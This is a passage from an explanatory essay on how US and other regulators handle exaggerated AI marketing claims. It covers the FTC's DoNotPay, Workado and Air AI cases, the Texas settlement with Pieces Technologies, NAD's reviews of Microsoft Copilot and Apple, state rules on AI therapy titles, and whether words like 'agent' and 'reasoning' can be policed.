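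$193,000 ÷ (6 × $36) ≈ 894 annual subscriptions.

The order does not ban the words "robot lawyer" outright. If DoNotPay built a much better product and qualified people found that it matched a lawyer's work, the company could advertise that.

Two advocacy groups wanted stricter terms in the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) refused both requests because the order already required evidence for any claim about performance. Refusing the disclaimers probably made little difference to customers, because such notices have had weak effects in experiments. Audits might have helped more, since they could find bad legal advice even when a product's advertising made only modest claims.

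### Accuracy rates

A claimed accuracy rate is easier to test than a job title. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" and claimed it could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes a model trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers were submitting marketing text. On AI-written text that was not academic, the detector was right about 53% of the time. At that rate, it would miss about 47 of 100 AI-written blog posts, compared with 2 at the claimed accuracy and about 50 for a coin toss.

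The FTC voted 3 to 0 to approve the final order, which bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The order addresses the accuracy claim and does not require a new product name. The proposed order required evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because a detector that recognized text from 2023 chatbots might fail on text from newer ones.

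It is less clear how much evidence is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards were still developing but would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found accuracy figures advertised by Pieces Technologies "likely inaccurate". The company sold software that summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output.

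Suppose the rate meant errors per summary. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To support the claim, they would need

3 ÷ *n* < 1 ÷ 100,000, so *n* > 300,000.

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take people with medical training 25,000 hours, even if they never found a severe error. A hospital that saw the figure could reasonably have asked what testing Pieces did, which this calculation does not show.

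Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. The company agreed to explain clearly what its accuracy measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Kelley Drye also quoted the company's claim that its software drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Next to a tiny error rate, that phrase could suggest to busy staff that the notes hardly need checking.

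### An "agent" that replaces the sales team

Air AI made the claims closest to those now common for AI agents. It sold small businesses a package for $15,000 to $30,000, and licenses to use and resell its software for $25,000 to $100,000. Its main selling point was software that would phone customers and replace sales staff with "AI agents". In its complaint, the FTC (2025) quoted the company's claims that the software had "perfect recall", could act on its own across more than 5,000 applications, and "requires zero management".

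"Zero management" is a clear claim that the software needs no supervision. According to the complaint, customers had to prepare answers to every question a caller might ask. The software often failed to place calls, schedule appointments or record email addresses, and some buyers never received it.

One licensee spent months preparing the software to answer a building company's customers. It read aloud parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers when the script had none. The licensee decided the software wasn't fit to show to the building company.

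DLA Piper (2025) read the case as a sign that the FTC was paying attention to AI agents and to tools sold as a way to cut staff. That is fair, but the charges dealt mostly with false promises about earnings and refunds, and only partly with performance. The complaint also used "agent" in two senses. When Air AI said its software could do the job of a "full time agent", it meant a human employee, the usual sense in a call center. The settlement therefore offers little guidance on "agent" as a name for software that plans and carries out tasks.

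In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Air AI and its operators that included an $18 million judgment, but suspended most of it because they could not pay. They had to pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities. The cheapest license cost $25,000, so customers who borrowed money to buy the product are unlikely to recover much of it.

### Shared names and missing features

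The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, reviews ads for the US advertising industry. Companies follow its recommendations voluntarily, but it can refer those that refuse to the FTC. It has reviewed a well-known AI product name more directly than the FTC did in the cases above.

Microsoft uses the name "Copilot" across its office software, including Word, Excel and a separate tool called Business Chat. The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed the company's claims on its own initiative, and its *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) found some supported but recommended changing or dropping others. One problem was that customers might not realize that Business Chat worked differently from Copilot inside the individual apps. According to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025), NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose the tool's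 important limits. Microsoft agreed to follow NAD's recommendations.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) found that the name "Copilot" was a problem because Microsoft gave it to products with different abilities. The finding does not show whether the name leads people to check the software's work less.

NAD also objected to Microsoft's productivity figures. The company had advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10. NAD found that the study measured perceived productivity, which did not support an objective claim. The objection is sound, because in the letter-recognition experiment with an imaginary AI, people expected far more improvement than their scores showed.

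Apple advertised "Apple Intelligence", a set of AI features for the iPhone 16, as "Available Now", but released some of the features months later. In its summary of the case, BBB National Programs criticized Apple for placing "Available Now" at the top of the page without a qualification. A customer could easily have concluded that everything listed below it was ready to use.

Buyers also sued Apple over a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, alleging that the company had sold phones by promoting AI features that did not yet exist. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Apple did not admit wrongdoing. Owners can receive up to $95 per device. Before lawyers' fees and other costs, the fund would cover about 2.6 million devices at $95 each, or 10 million at $25.

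A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval after a hearing on July 8, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Owners have until December 21, 2026, to file a claim. 9to5Mac reported that the final hearing is on September 29, 2027, and that payments will follow at least 60 days later.

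The Siri claims resemble Tesla's use of "Capability", since both companies sold hardware partly on the promise of future software. Apple settled about 14 months after the first lawsuit, while Tesla is still fighting its owners' class action. One likely reason for the difference is that it is easy to establish whether a feature has been released. According to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*, the iPhone owners' lawyers still saw risks in going to trial, including rapid changes in technology and the possibility that Apple would release the features in the meantime.

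### Titles reserved for licensed people

California has taken a stricter approach to medical titles. AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, applies the state's existing limits on health-care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans advertising and replies from an AI product that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

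Other states regulate AI "therapy" in different ways:

- **Illinois** restricts the service itself. Since August 2025, companies may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Calling the product a "companion" would not make AI therapy legal.
- **Nevada** forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.
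- **Utah** allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and not human.

Utah's rule is the least restrictive and probably the least effective at preventing over-reliance, because a similar banner had no detectable effect in the experiment with a flattering chatbot. The disclosure may still help someone who believes they are writing to a person.

When a law restricts the use of a term, as with a protected term for cars, the regulator does not have to prove what customers think the term means. The table compares this approach with the ordinary deception test.

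| | Reserved professional title | Case-by-case deception test |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must show | The company used the title, or implied a license, without having one | The claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers, or the company lacks evidence for it |
| If the product works as well as a professional | The title is still forbidden | The company can defend the claim with evidence |
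| If the company invents a new name | The name may escape the rule | The test still applies |
| Main weakness | It can keep accurate products from describing themselves clearly | Cases are slow, and often follow the harm |

Suppose a company sells an "AI Doctor" that identifies skin diseases as accurately as dermatologists do. The company could use a good clinical trial to defend itself against a charge of deception, but the software would still have no medical license, so the name would probably break California's law. If a competitor sold a much worse product as "SkinGuide", that law might not apply, and a regulator would have to challenge the competitor's claims about accuracy.

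Legally reserving a title works best when the title implies something besides skill. Patients can complain about a doctor to a licensing board, which can stop the doctor from practicing. Patients may get equally good advice from software, but without this protection.

Such rules also need enforcement. California's State Bar began investigating DoNotPay for practicing law without a license in November 2021. The company's chief executive promised in January 2022 to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". But the FTC found that the company was still using it in the Apple and Google app stores in November 2023, more than four months after the State Bar had sent a cease-and-desist notice.

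### Why "agent" and "reasoning" are harder to challenge

A regulator can check the name "Full Self-Driving" against a fairly clear fact, which is that the driver must supervise the car. "Agent" is harder to check because it has no fixed meaning. It can describe a program that books one appointment or one that works for hours without help, so a regulator would first have to show what ordinary buyers understand by the word.

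A customer might reasonably interpret the word "reasoning" in a model's name as either a description of a technique or a promise of sound answers. The company selling the model could therefore argue that the word only describes a technique, and that a promise of sound answers is too vague to test. The FTC would need evidence that a significant minority of buyers understand the word as such a promise.

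Vaguer labels such as "AI-powered" have received little direct scrutiny. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* identifies only one 2025 NAD decision that directly examined both the technical evidence for such a claim and the advertising's message.

AI software also changes faster than regulators and courts resolve cases. During a case as long as California's against Tesla, a chatbot company might replace its model many times, and an "agent" that failed most tasks at the start might complete them by the end. An order about the name would then be less useful, since the name may have become accurate. The improvement would not excuse the original claim, however, because the FTC's orders require a company to have evidence when it makes the claim.

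These obstacles would be smallest in cases of plain "agent washing". If a company sold a fixed script as an "agent that plans its own work", a regulator could examine the software and show that it did no planning. Regulators may also find it easier to challenge the claims surrounding a label than the label itself, as with Air AI's promise of "zero management".

The same problem of meaning would arise under British and EU law. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, even with statements that are literally true. Neither law defines "agent" or "reasoning", so an authority would have to consider how the average consumer would understand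 the whole advertisement.

### The case against stricter rules

Strict rules on names could keep useful software from people who need it. Andrew Ferguson made a version of this argument when he voted for the DoNotPay case as an FTC commissioner, before becoming the agency's chairman in January 2025. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he supported punishing false claims but doubted that aggressively protecting "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would help the public if software gave accurate advice or its maker honestly advertised something less.

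His argument is strongest for people who can't afford a lawyer. Without legal software, they may have only a free template or no help at all. If a company isn't allowed to say plainly that its product does some of a lawyer's work, these customers may never find it. Professionals also have a financial interest in rules that reserve their titles, even when the rules protect clients as well.

Ferguson also argued that Congress had given the FTC power to police deception, not to regulate AI in general. The agency moved further in that direction in December 2025, when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson had dissented when the FTC first brought that case. The FTC still acts against false advertising, and it approved the Workado and Air AI settlements under his leadership. Together, these decisions suggest that the agency is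 more willing to punish a company for lying about its AI than for selling a tool that customers might misuse.

Cost is another objection. A large company can pay for surveys and repeated tests each time it updates a model, but a small one may not be able to. If a rule required proof for every use of the word "agent", only the biggest companies might be able to use the word, even if their competitors' products were just as good.

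These arguments work better against banning words than against requiring evidence for specific claims. DoNotPay could have asked a few lawyers to review a sample of its letters at modest cost. The evidence required can also depend on the risk, so an agent that suggests recipes needs less testing than one that summarizes medical records.

The present approach is weak because companies may find it cheaper to exaggerate first and settle later. A possible remedy appears in Workado's proposed order, which required the company to post a description of its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A similar rule for products called "agents" could require a company to publish how many tasks of each kind the software finished without help, and which version the company tested. The company could keep the name, and customers would have some basis for deciding how much of the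 software's work to check.
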